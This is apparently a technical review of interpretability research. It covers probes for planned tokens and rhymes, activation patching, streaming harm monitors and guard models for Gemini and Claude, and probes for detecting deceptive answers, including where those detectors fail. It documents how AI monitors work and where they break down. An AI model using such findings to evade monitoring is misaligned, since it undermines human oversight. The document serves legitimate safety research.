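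### What to compare a probe with

A probe needs a baseline harder to beat than random guessing. The simplest such baselines for predicting tokens are a unigram model, which uses only how common each token is, and a bigram model, which uses how often one token follows another.

A more demanding baseline is a predictor that receives the prompt's text and the same labels, but no activations. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's success is not evidence that the model had computed anything about its response. For example, *LARFT (2026)*, a paper about following length instructions, interprets a high correlation between a probe's prediction at the first generated token and the final length as a sign that the model had "implicitly decided on the response length". But if the prompt asks for 200 words, any predictor that can find that number will do well. Similarly, a probe that predicts whether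 an answer will be correct may only be detecting difficult questions.

The text-only predictor has to be about as limited as the probe. A second copy of the language model would predict every greedy response perfectly from the prompt, so no probe could beat it.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested a probe in small symbolic worlds where a model chose between paths. The probe had to predict from the model's state where an unchosen path would have led. It got both members of a matched pair right in 2.0% of 293 pairs, far below the 19.5% achieved by a baseline given the text and the model's choice.

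A follow-up found that the task was flawed, because a decoder that identified the chosen option could work out the unchosen one by elimination. Sion then built pairs of worlds in which the choice and the states representing the candidates were identical, but a different unchosen path continued in each. A decoder that reads only those identical inputs must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can be right at most half the time. The probe read more than those inputs but scored 52.1%, which was not significantly better than chance ($p = 0.18$). Sion notes that a failed probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

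Limiting the probe's capacity also helps, since a small probe can make fewer inferences of its own. Dong and colleagues varied the size of their probes' hidden layer from 1 to 1,024 units and found that performance stopped improving by 128, so the probes did not need to be very large. But a small probe can still learn simple associations, such as the one between henhouses and foxes.

Probes are usually less accurate the further ahead they predict, though there are exceptions. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan? (2026)* tested predictions up to eight tokens ahead in written reasoning. The models' internal states gave limited foresight except on tasks such as parity, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning (2026)* had models generate random samples and interpreted the predictability of future tokens as planning. As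 a model's own output accumulated, the share of variance explained by its internal states rose to nearly 0.8 for one model and approached 1.0 for another. In both cases, a predictor that saw only the earlier text might also have done well, because the next part of a regular sequence can be predicted from the part before it.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Interest in these probes grew with *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which measured how much one activation in the 28-layer model GPT-J-6B contains about tokens beyond the next one. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts "New", and a linear map from the activation at "in" might already predict "York". The paper tested only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly. There, linear maps from a middle layer predicted the token after the next one about 25% of the time, compared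 with 20.1% for a bigram model.

Another method, which exceeded 48%, transplanted the activation into a new run of the model, after ten vectors that the researchers had trained to bring out the information. This run also received the token in between, so it predicted "York" with "New" already in its input, and the model's remaining layers did much of the processing. The higher figure is therefore more an estimate of what the model can extract from the activation with this help than of what the activation contains on its own.

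In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two explanations for why early states help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one token that is useless for the next prediction but may help later. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the next prediction, and the same information happens to be useful at later steps.

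Training can encourage pre-caching because later tokens read earlier states. Let $\theta_i$ be the model's weights as used at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ the prediction error at position $j$. Ordinary training follows the gradient

$$\nabla \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j.$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward the model for doing work at $i$ that reduces the error at $j$. Wu and colleagues removed these terms and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier states, but training never rewarded it for storing anything in them for later use. The myopia gap is the difference in performance between an ordinary model and a myopic one, and it measures how much pre-caching helps.

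They first tried this on an artificial task that strongly favours pre-caching. At each step the model received a random number $x_n$. Usually it only had to return that number, but sometimes it had to return

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}).$$

A two-layer model does much better if it computes and saves each number's sine when the number arrives. Even when the sum was required only 1% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. Since $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$, about nine in ten saved sines were never needed.

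Wu and colleagues then used a linear probe to confirm that the ordinary model had computed the sine by the end of its first layer. The probe could not have computed the sine itself, because $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have almost no linear correlation. Few other designs properly rule out that possibility, but this one requires a target that the probe is known to be unable to calculate.

In ordinary language, pre-caching mattered much less. The prediction losses for GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, were:

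| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier states | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept 94% of the benefit of reading earlier states, so most of that benefit came from breadcrumbs. Among models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in the larger ones. Saying that a model pre-caches is a weaker claim than saying that it plans, since a model can store the value of a sine for later without having chosen anything it will write.

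### Testing whether the model uses the information

Activation patching tests more directly whether the model uses the information, because the result doesn't depend on the probe or its training labels. The researcher replaces an internal state in one run with the state from a prompt that led to a different continuation, then checks whether the patched run's output changes to match that continuation.

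Hanna and Ameisen applied this to one of the tasks from Dong and colleagues. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. Their probes reproduced the earlier success for Llama-3-8B, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 on four animals. They then replaced the last prompt token's activations at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal.

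The model switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change. The probe had found information at the last token that the model mostly did not need there, presumably because it could infer the animal again from the rest of the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that the relevant information might be spread over several features, and Llama-3-8B did respond more than the other models. But the words before the animal also showed no sign of a plan. In one continuation, the model described a fox as "small" and "curious", words that would suit many other animals.

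### Rhymes at the line break

Rhyme is a better test of planning because it constrains a word several tokens ahead. Ma and Rui used it to compare probing with patching in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. A typical prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave a first line ending in "fright". The model might end the second line with "night".

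The researchers had another language model write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and recorded each model's greedy completion. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word on 1,000 of these examples and tested them on the other 200. They used a separate probe for each layer and position, including the last word of the first line, the newline after it, and the first words of the second line.

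The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the newline on average. On ordinary text, probes that predicted eight tokens ahead did no better than a unigram model. On couplets, probes at the newline did far better. In the largest model of each family, they also beat probes at the following words, even though those words are closer to the rhyme. The largest difference in accuracy between the newline and the first word of the second line grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, only the largest models had a difference clearly above zero.

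This result alone does not show that large models choose a rhyme before starting the line. The newline comes right after "fright", or after "fright" and a comma, so attention could have merely copied the sound of "fright" to the newline. A probe could then have learned that "fright" often leads to "night", a possibility Ma and Rui raise. A linear probe can also be very large. With one row for each of Gemma's 262,208 tokens and 5,376 numbers in each activation, $W$ has about 1.4 billion entries. Testing on new couplets guards against memorised examples, but not against a learned association between rhyming words.

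For the patching, they wrote five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". Each prompt also supplied the opening words of the second line, which were the same in both. They copied states from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and generated 20 continuations per pair. The score was the share of continuations that rhymed with "fear". The results for patching every layer at one position were:

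| Model | Last word of the first line | Newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the newline. Patching one layer at a time showed that the information got there around layer 30 of 62. In the early layers, changing the state at the last word had a large effect and changing the newline had little. Around layer 30, the effect at the last word fell sharply and the effect at the newline rose, peaking at 0.63 at layer 33. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, changing the last word remained effective throughout the layers. These models apparently got the rhyme from the word itself and did not rely on the copy that the probe had found at the newline.

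Replacing the state with zeros, or with a state from an unrelated sentence, produced almost no rhymes with the second word. So the effect depended on what the inserted state represented, not just on the original being replaced. Adding the average difference between two rhyme groups to the state, instead of replacing it, produced the same split between the models.

Ma and Rui also traced how the rhyme reached the newline in Gemma-3-27B. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own attention weights. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly the newline attended to the last word. Changing any one head had no effect. Changing the top five together, so that they carried only the other word's information to the newline, produced the new rhyme in 57% of continuations, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the complete state at the best layer. Changing random sets of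 heads had no effect.

The experiment used only five prompt pairs, and the 95% interval around the peak of 0.63 runs from 0.48 to 0.78. The difference from the other models is still much too large to be noise. The experiment doesn't show how specific the plan was, because the score counted any word that rhymed with "fear". Gemma may have carried forward only the sound, not a particular word.

### What counts as a plan

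Hanna and Ameisen define planning more strictly. A model must have an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept more than one token later.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from answering correctly. That would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

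*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for both conditions. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. One couplet began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the newline, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the model went on to write that "his hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the final word changed too. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, adds that the researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, and that an injected word appeared in the line in 70% of 25 poems.

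Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called implicit planning universal. They needed no dictionary. To move a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they added the vector

$$v = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{pain}} - \bar h_{\text{sick}})$$

to one activation, where each $\bar h$ is the average over 85 first lines with that rhyme. Applied to the last word of the first line, this changed the rhyme in every model.

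Maar and colleagues' measurements agree with Ma and Rui's, although the word "universal" seems to contradict Ma and Rui's finding that only one model used the newline. When Maar and colleagues applied the vector at the newline instead, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. So the difference between Gemma3 27B and models such as Qwen3-32B comes from the models rather than the method.

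The disagreement is about what an effect at "fright", the last word of the first line, means. Changing the model's state at that word in an early layer is much like changing the word in the prompt. A model that wrote its second line without a plan, and used "fright" to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end, would respond in the same way. Showing that the model planned the rhyme therefore also requires evidence that it was preparing for the rhyme during the words in between.

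Maar and colleagues tested this by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in the missing word. If the rest of the second line had been written to lead up to the rhyme, the model should often restore the rhyme without seeing the first line. All the models did so more often than chance, and when the second line had been written with the vector added, they tended to fill in a word that fit the new rhyme. The poem's subject may explain some of this. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, and a second line about darkness may well end in "light". The averaged vector could encode such subjects as well as the sound.

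Hanna and Ameisen got a less favourable result for Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a new one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes, so they met the condition for forward planning. But the words the models wrote under this intervention did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. When the researchers kept strengthening its features, the models produced it just as often after the original words of the second line.

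Both teams tested Qwen3 models, so their results more likely differ because of the tests than because of the models. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, leaving the second line's own words as the only clue. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the intervention, either of which could hide a small contribution from the words in between. Backward planning in these couplets is probably real but weak, and the larger models in Hanna and Ameisen's experiment showed a slight effect in that direction.

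### Planning on one task and improvising on another

Whether a small model plans ahead can also depend on the task. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which answered with a line about "a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed to a later word and if suppressing it early changed the next token, changed the tokens in between and removed the later word. No feature met these criteria, and those for "habit" had an effect only just before the model wrote the word.

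The same model did pass the test on some programming problems. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which requires the code `x[1]`. A feature for "1" was active several tokens earlier, and suppressing it made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma that leads to the sorting rule. Nainani and colleagues' negative result shows that a model can complete a rhyme without any sign of a plan, but they tested only a few couplets, so it doesn't refute the averages in Maar and colleagues' larger study.

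Jacopin also found that the newline had no effect on rhymes in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Injecting a feature for "around" raised the probability of that word from about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ to 0.457 in one example, but only at the last token of the prompt. The prompt ended just before the rhyming word, so the injection affected the next token and doesn't meet the condition for forward planning. The first version of the paper called this position the planning site, and a correction in July 2026 renamed it the commitment site.

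The strongest evidence for planning in open models spans just two tokens. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection? (2026)* applied a probe like Pal and colleagues' to such choices. In late layers, the probe could predict the word after the article from the same state the model used to choose the article.

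Hanna and Ameisen showed that Qwen-3 models use information about a planned word to choose the article before it. At "is", they found features for the planned word, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while strengthening random features did not help. The effect was much weaker when the researchers prevented the planned-word features from acting through other features, so the model needed an intermediate step to turn the planned word into a choice of article, and wasn't simply treating "accountant" and "an" as similar words.

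Only the 14-billion-parameter model consistently chose "an" when it should. The two smallest always chose "a", even though they could often name the right profession once they had the correct article. All these open models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Planning increased with size in this experiment, so the lack of longer plans in these models is poor evidence that stronger models don't make them.

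## Probes that read a whole response before judging an early token

A probe that predicts a rhyme reads a single activation, but probes that check responses for harm or deception usually read many, because the evidence could be anywhere in the text. If such a probe reads a finished response, its score at an early token can depend on what the model wrote later.

### Turning many token scores into one

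A linear probe gives each token the score $s_t = w \cdot h_t + b$, where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$. To judge a response of $T$ tokens, it has to pool these scores into one. The simplest ways are to take the mean or the maximum:

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad S_{\text{max}} = \max_{t \le T} s_t.$$

Attention pooling learns a vector $q$ that determines how much each token counts:

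$$S_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t s_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(q \cdot h_j)}.$$

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also tried using only the last token's score and taking the highest average score over any short window of tokens.

Suppose a 100-token response is harmless through token 79 and harmful from token 80 on. The probe gives each token a score $s_t$, which is 0 if the token is harmless and 1 if it is harmful. Its attention weights are proportional to $\exp(3s_t)$, so a harmful token counts about 20 times as much as a harmless one. A second response has the same first 79 tokens but a harmless ending of the same length.

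| | Harmful ending | Harmless ending |
|---|---|---|
| Score of token 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.21 | 0 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0 |
| Attention pooling | 0.84 | 0 |
| Attention weight of token 5 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

Token 5 has the same score in both cases because the probe computes it from $h_5$ alone. The pooled scores differ, as they should, because they describe different responses. Token 5's attention weight also differs, because the denominator includes every later token. A chart of the weights would make token 5 look five times as important in the harmless response, although the model's state at that token is the same in both.

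A monitor can pool the first $t$ tokens and update the result as the model writes, so the score at each step uses only tokens already written. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this that takes little compute, even for attention pooling.

### Probes whose attention runs in both directions

A two-way probe gives every token its own weighted average over the whole response:

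$$p_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_{tj} v_j + b\Big), \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{T} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i)}.$$

The probe computes $q_t$ from the activation at token $t$, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ from the activation at token $j$. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The probe uses the same kind of attention as the model, except that its sums run to $T$ instead of stopping at $t$, so every token's score can change with the suffix.

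Suppose again that the weights favour harmful tokens by 20 to 1, and that the probe computes $p_t = \sigma(10m - 5)$, where $m$ is the weighted average of the token scores. With the harmful ending, $m$ is 0.84, so the probe gives token 5 a probability of 0.97. With the harmless ending, $m$ is 0 and the probability drops to 0.007. The model's activation at token 5 is the same both times, so the higher probability comes from tokens 80 to 100. If the sums stopped at $t$, the probe would give token 5 a probability of 0.007 with either ending. With the harmful ending, the probability would first pass 0.5 at token 83, three tokens after the harm begins.

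The swap shows that the two-way score is no evidence about the model's state at token 5, but the model may still have been likely to do harm at that point. A researcher can estimate how likely by sampling many continuations from token 5, as with "The bank". *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) applies this method at every token to track how the likely outcomes change as a text grows. *Forking Fast* (2026), which uses a more efficient version of the method, reports that the distribution of outcomes usually stays the same or drifts slowly over long stretches, then changes sharply, sometimes at a single token. If the chance of harm jumped from 5% to 90% at token 78, a probe that gave all 100 tokens a score of 0.97 would not show the jump.

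No published study seems to isolate the effect of two-way attention in a probe on a one-way model. The closest work is *Just Pass Twice* (2026), which gives the model the same text twice and classifies each token from its second copy. Because the model itself combines the earlier and later text, the result doesn't show what a two-way probe adds. A direct test would train two probes on the same activations and labels that differ only in whether they can attend to later tokens. It would then compare their accuracy on finished responses and how much their scores for early tokens change when the later text changes.

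### Labels that come from the ending

The easiest way to label tokens is to label each response once and give every token in it the same label. In a harmful response, all the tokens before the harm begins then get hindsight labels. Labels assigned this way are often wrong about individual sentences. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, used a language model to label each sentence of 12,677 harmful responses to harmful prompts, and only 46% of the sentences were labeled harmful.

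As with the "bank" probe, a probe that reads only $h_t$ learns the average label for similar activations. If a fraction $p$ of the training tokens with a given activation have the label "bad", the standard loss for an output $q$ averages

$$-p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = p$. Here that average is the chance that the response turns out badly, given the prefix. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two exchanges that share a harmless opening, of which only one goes on to do harm. The loss pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful.

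A score of 0.5 here means that about half the training responses with such openings turned out to be harmful, not that the model is already doing harm or intends to. The score also depends on the mix of training examples. If half the training responses are harmful but only one in 1,000 is harmful in real use, an opening equally common in harmful and harmless responses would score 0.5 but lead to harm about once in 1,000 times.

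Cunningham and colleagues change the loss so that the probe can call the opening harmless. They average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens to get $z_t$, then weight the loss at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(z_{t'}/\tau)}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, a token where $z_t = -5$ has about 1/22,000 of the weight of one where $z_t = 5$. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful response low and add almost nothing to the loss, as long as it scores the harmful part high. In a harmless response, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so it adds a large loss. The label now means roughly that harm occurs somewhere in the exchange, which is true of a response that turns harmful at token 80.

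*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar result with sparse autoencoder features from a separate guard model. The method compares each feature's highest activation in safe and unsafe responses, picks the features that differ most (typically 32), and monitors those token by token. The labels cover whole responses, but a feature can be selected even if it activates strongly at only one token in a response.

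### Forecasts and present harm

Predicting whether a response will become harmful can give a very different result from judging whether it is already harmful. Suppose someone asks for dangerous instructions and the first five tokens of the reply are "Sure, here is how". Nine in ten continuations may be harmful, but those five tokens contain no dangerous information.

In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) test separately whether a partial response is likely to lead to harmful text and whether it is already harmful. They use both tests to label training data for a streaming guard, a model that checks text as another model produces it. For each response already labelled unsafe or controversial, they have several language models continue every prefix. The first test counts a prefix as harmful if at least 85% of its continuations are unsafe or controversial. For the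 second, another model judges the prefix alone, with instructions not to predict what comes next. The first token at which both tests indicate harm marks the start, and every later token gets the response's label. They added the second test because models can continue harmless text in harmful ways, so the continuations alone would put the start too early.

These tests show where the text is likely to lead and what it contains so far, but neither measures what the model intends. As with planned rhymes, a claim about intention requires evidence from the model's own activations and an intervention showing that those activations affect what the model writes.

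### Accuracy with part of a response

Li and colleagues measured how well classifiers trained on finished responses judge unfinished ones. They fine-tuned four classifiers that read the response's text rather than another model's activations. They tested each on whole responses and on growing prefixes, counting a response as harmful after a set number of alarms. They scored the classifiers by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses.

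| Classifier | Whole responses | Growing prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 96.4 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 78.6 |

False alarms caused most of the loss. The 7-billion-parameter classifier caught 98% of harmful responses from prefixes, up from 92%, but the share of harmless responses it passed fell from 93% to 63%. A classifier that classifies at every token has many more chances to raise a false alarm, so the loss is poor evidence that the prefixes contained too little information.

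Training on labels for individual tokens closed the gap. Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter monitor scored 97.5, and their monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of the tokens on average. Its training was also designed to use the ending. When the monitor judged a complete response harmful, the loss raised the highest token score in that response, wherever the token was. Among Zhao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter guards, the version that reads whole responses averaged an F1 score of 83.9 on English responses and the streaming version averaged 81.1, but the two also differ in design.

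The best measurements for activations come from *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025). They trained linear probes on the activations of models that write out their reasoning before answering, to predict whether the answer to a harmful request would be safe. To label each prefix, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence, had the model answer from there, and checked whether that answer was safe. Each label therefore describes what the model would do from that prefix, not how the original response ended.

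They then applied the probe to partial reasoning to predict the model's final answer. Its F1 score rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Guessing at the base rate scored 27 in their main test with the same model family and benchmark, so the prompt alone seems to account for much of the early accuracy. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model's eventual stance may be largely settled early in its reasoning. The results fit that only partly, since later sentences kept improving the prediction.

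A guard can also raise the alarm before a response becomes harmful. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that its guard read between 4.67% and 26.69% of the response tokens, depending on the benchmark, before its first unsafe verdict. These figures measure how much text a provider can avoid generating, but not whether the harm had begun. Fang and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses. Li and colleagues' monitor and Zhao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter streaming guard both tended to raise the alarm before that token, while Fang and colleagues' own method closely matched the human marks.

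Zhao and colleagues got a better result for their guard. In nearly 86% of 813 responses, its first alarm fell in the sentence that people had marked as the start of the harm. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a sentence is an easier target than a token, and Fang and colleagues used only responses in which the unsafe part was easy to locate.

### Misuse probes in Gemini and Claude

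Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. The researchers' own probes score finished prompts, not responses, and the researchers did not study whether a probe could flag a response partway through. The model processes the whole prompt before it starts to answer, so the score uses no information that the model lacked at that point.

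The choice of pooling made a large difference on very long prompts. Among probes trained only on short prompts, those using mean pooling missed 99.1% of attacks in long ones, because a short request hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Attention pooling missed 87.9%, and a probe that takes the highest attention-weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens missed 3.0%. Maximum pooling can wrongly flag harmless text, since a longer text has more tokens that might score high by accident. One such probe missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

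Cunningham and colleagues' probe scores text as Claude produces it. At each token it reads the activations of every layer and updates a running average. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one serious vulnerability.

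The researchers compared probe designs on about 7,000 recorded attacks. They judged harm over the whole response and counted an attack as stopped if the alarm came at any point, even during a harmless opening or after most of the harmful text. The results are good evidence that the system blocks attacks, but they provide little evidence about whether a high score marks the moment when harm begins.

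### Deception probes

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced several linear probes for deception. They trained one on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, using the activations at all but the last five tokens of each statement. Its labels come from the instruction, which precedes those tokens, so they aren't hindsight labels. They trained another on role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to tell the truth or to deceive.

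In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested these and other probes on finished answers. For each factual question, they collected a true answer from a model acting as an ordinary assistant and a false one from the same model playing a character such as a flat-earther. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt and tested the probes again. The results for Llama 3.3 70B are AUROC scores, where 1 means the probe separates true from false answers perfectly and 0.5 is chance.

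| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.980 | 0.976 |

In the original arrangement, the prompt alone reveals which answers are false. A probe that detected the flat-earther prompt could report a lie at the first token of the answer, before the model had stated anything. The suffix test would not catch this mistake, because the clue comes from earlier text. When both answers follow the same prompt, the clue is gone, and the two probes that fell below chance ranked false answers above true ones more than half the time.

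The last two probes in the table can judge only a complete answer. The "Did you lie?" probe reads the model's state as the model replies to a question asked after the answer, and von Klinski and colleagues' own probe reads the state at the token that closes the answer. Both states come after the whole answer, so judging the answer from them does not use information the model did not yet have. These probes do not show when the model began to lie.

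### Sorting finished transcripts

A classifier used to remove harmful responses from a training set, or to choose conversations for human review, should read the whole text, because the ending is evidence of what kind of response it is. In Kramár and colleagues' synthetic multi-turn attacks, for example, the conversation starts with harmless or ambiguous questions and becomes openly malicious only after several turns.

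Labelling a single token can also require later text. The first step of a recipe may look harmless until the ninth step makes clear what the recipe is for, and someone deleting the recipe should delete the first step too. Research on ordinary language tasks supports reading in both directions. *Acquiring Bidirectionality via Large and Small Language Models* (2024) reports that the three best systems on a standard test of finding names in text, and the three best on a standard test of finding relationships, were all based on two-way models.

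A two-way probe that marks token 5 of the 100-token response as harmful may therefore be correct in the sense that the token belongs to a harmful response. A reviewer who also wants to know when the response turned harmful can use the two-way probe to select the transcript, then look for the turning point with a probe that reads only the preceding tokens.

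## Descriptions of internal states written by another model

Researchers can build a probe only for a property they have already thought of. To find out what else a model represents, they need descriptions in words. A large model has too many features for people to describe, so researchers use another language model to write the descriptions. That model may have access to text the explained model had not yet processed, and it also has its own knowledge, so its description of a state can include information that the state did not contain.

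### How a feature gets its label

Automatic labelling began with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 received sequences of tokens with the neuron's activation on each token (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, lecture notes *Automated Interpretability*). To score an explanation, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activations on a text, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the actual activations. According to OpenAI's summary, more than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

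Later work moved to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are easier to describe. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, use the following steps:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature, select 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fires. Mark the firing tokens and list how strongly the feature fired on each.
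3. Have Llama 3.1 70B write a short description of what the passages have in common.
4. Give the description to a scoring model and test how well it predicts firing in other passages.

Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. For one score, called detection, the scoring model receives unmarked passages and predicts which of them activate the feature. For another, called fuzzing, it receives passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marks are right. Typical labels scored about 0.75 on both, and random labels about 0.5.

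The label depends on which passages the labelling model is given. From only the strongest examples of one feature, the model described it as representing buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The feature also fired on "buff" and "Buffy". A label based on the full range of examples included these words and raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

### What the labelling model reads

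In Paulo and colleagues' passages, the firing token can be at any position, so the labelling model usually reads the text after it too. An optional version of their prompt shows how to use the surrounding text. Its worked example, about idioms, includes the observation that an exclamation mark follows some of them.

People who check labels by hand see later text too. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features, lists passages for a feature that fires on "next", including "next to the shoes of the man behind him", "The next day" and "Our next encounter". The words after "next" tell the reader which sense is meant, but they cannot have affected whether the feature fired on "next", so a label that says the firing depends on them is wrong.

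### Three labels for one feature

Suppose a feature fires on "New", and all 40 passages continue with "York". The labelling model might describe the feature as "New York", but "the word New" and "predicts York" fit the passages just as well.

The usual scores could be nearly perfect for all three labels, because the passages where the feature fires contain "New York", and random passages where it doesn't fire rarely contain "New" at all. Paulo and colleagues point out that random passages cannot show whether a feature responds to a token in general or only in certain contexts.

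A better test combines two prefixes with two suffixes. The firing strengths below are invented, and the last three columns show each label's predictions.

| Passage | Firing on "New" | "New York" | "The word New" | "Predicts York" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Yankees play in New York | 8 | on | on | on |
| The Yankees play in New Zealand | 8 | off | on | on |
| Captain Cook mapped New Zealand | 0 | off | on | off |
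| Captain Cook mapped New York | 0 | on | on | off |

The first two rows share a prefix, so they must have the same firing strength, and so must the last two. The prediction based on the label "New York" changes with the suffix, so it must be wrong for one row in each pair. This error is hard to notice in ordinary text, which consists mostly of passages like those in the first and third rows.

The other two labels don't depend on the suffix, so the researcher has to change the prefix to tell them apart. If the feature had fired at 8 in all four rows, "the word New" would have been the right label. As it is, "predicts York" fits best, though "New in a text about baseball" would fit too, and the researcher would need more prefixes to rule that out.

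A simpler precaution is to cut off every passage after the firing token before the labelling model reads it. The labelling model can then mention "York" only if it guesses the word from the earlier text, which it may well do after reading "The Yankees play in New". Cutting also removes useful clues, such as the rest of an idiom. A reasonable compromise is to propose labels from complete passages and test them on cut and swapped ones.

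### Labels for what a feature does

"Predicts York" could also mean that the feature makes the model more likely to write "York". Labels based on where a feature fires are poor evidence for such causal claims. For example, OpenAI's summary describes a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations as causal claims and found that even the most confident ones had little to no causal efficacy.

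Paulo and colleagues describe some features by their effect on the output instead. One feature in Gemma 2 9B had no simple description in terms of the text that activated it, but strengthening it made the model write words to do with reputation. To score a description $z$ of this kind, they compare text generated with and without the intervention:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big].$$

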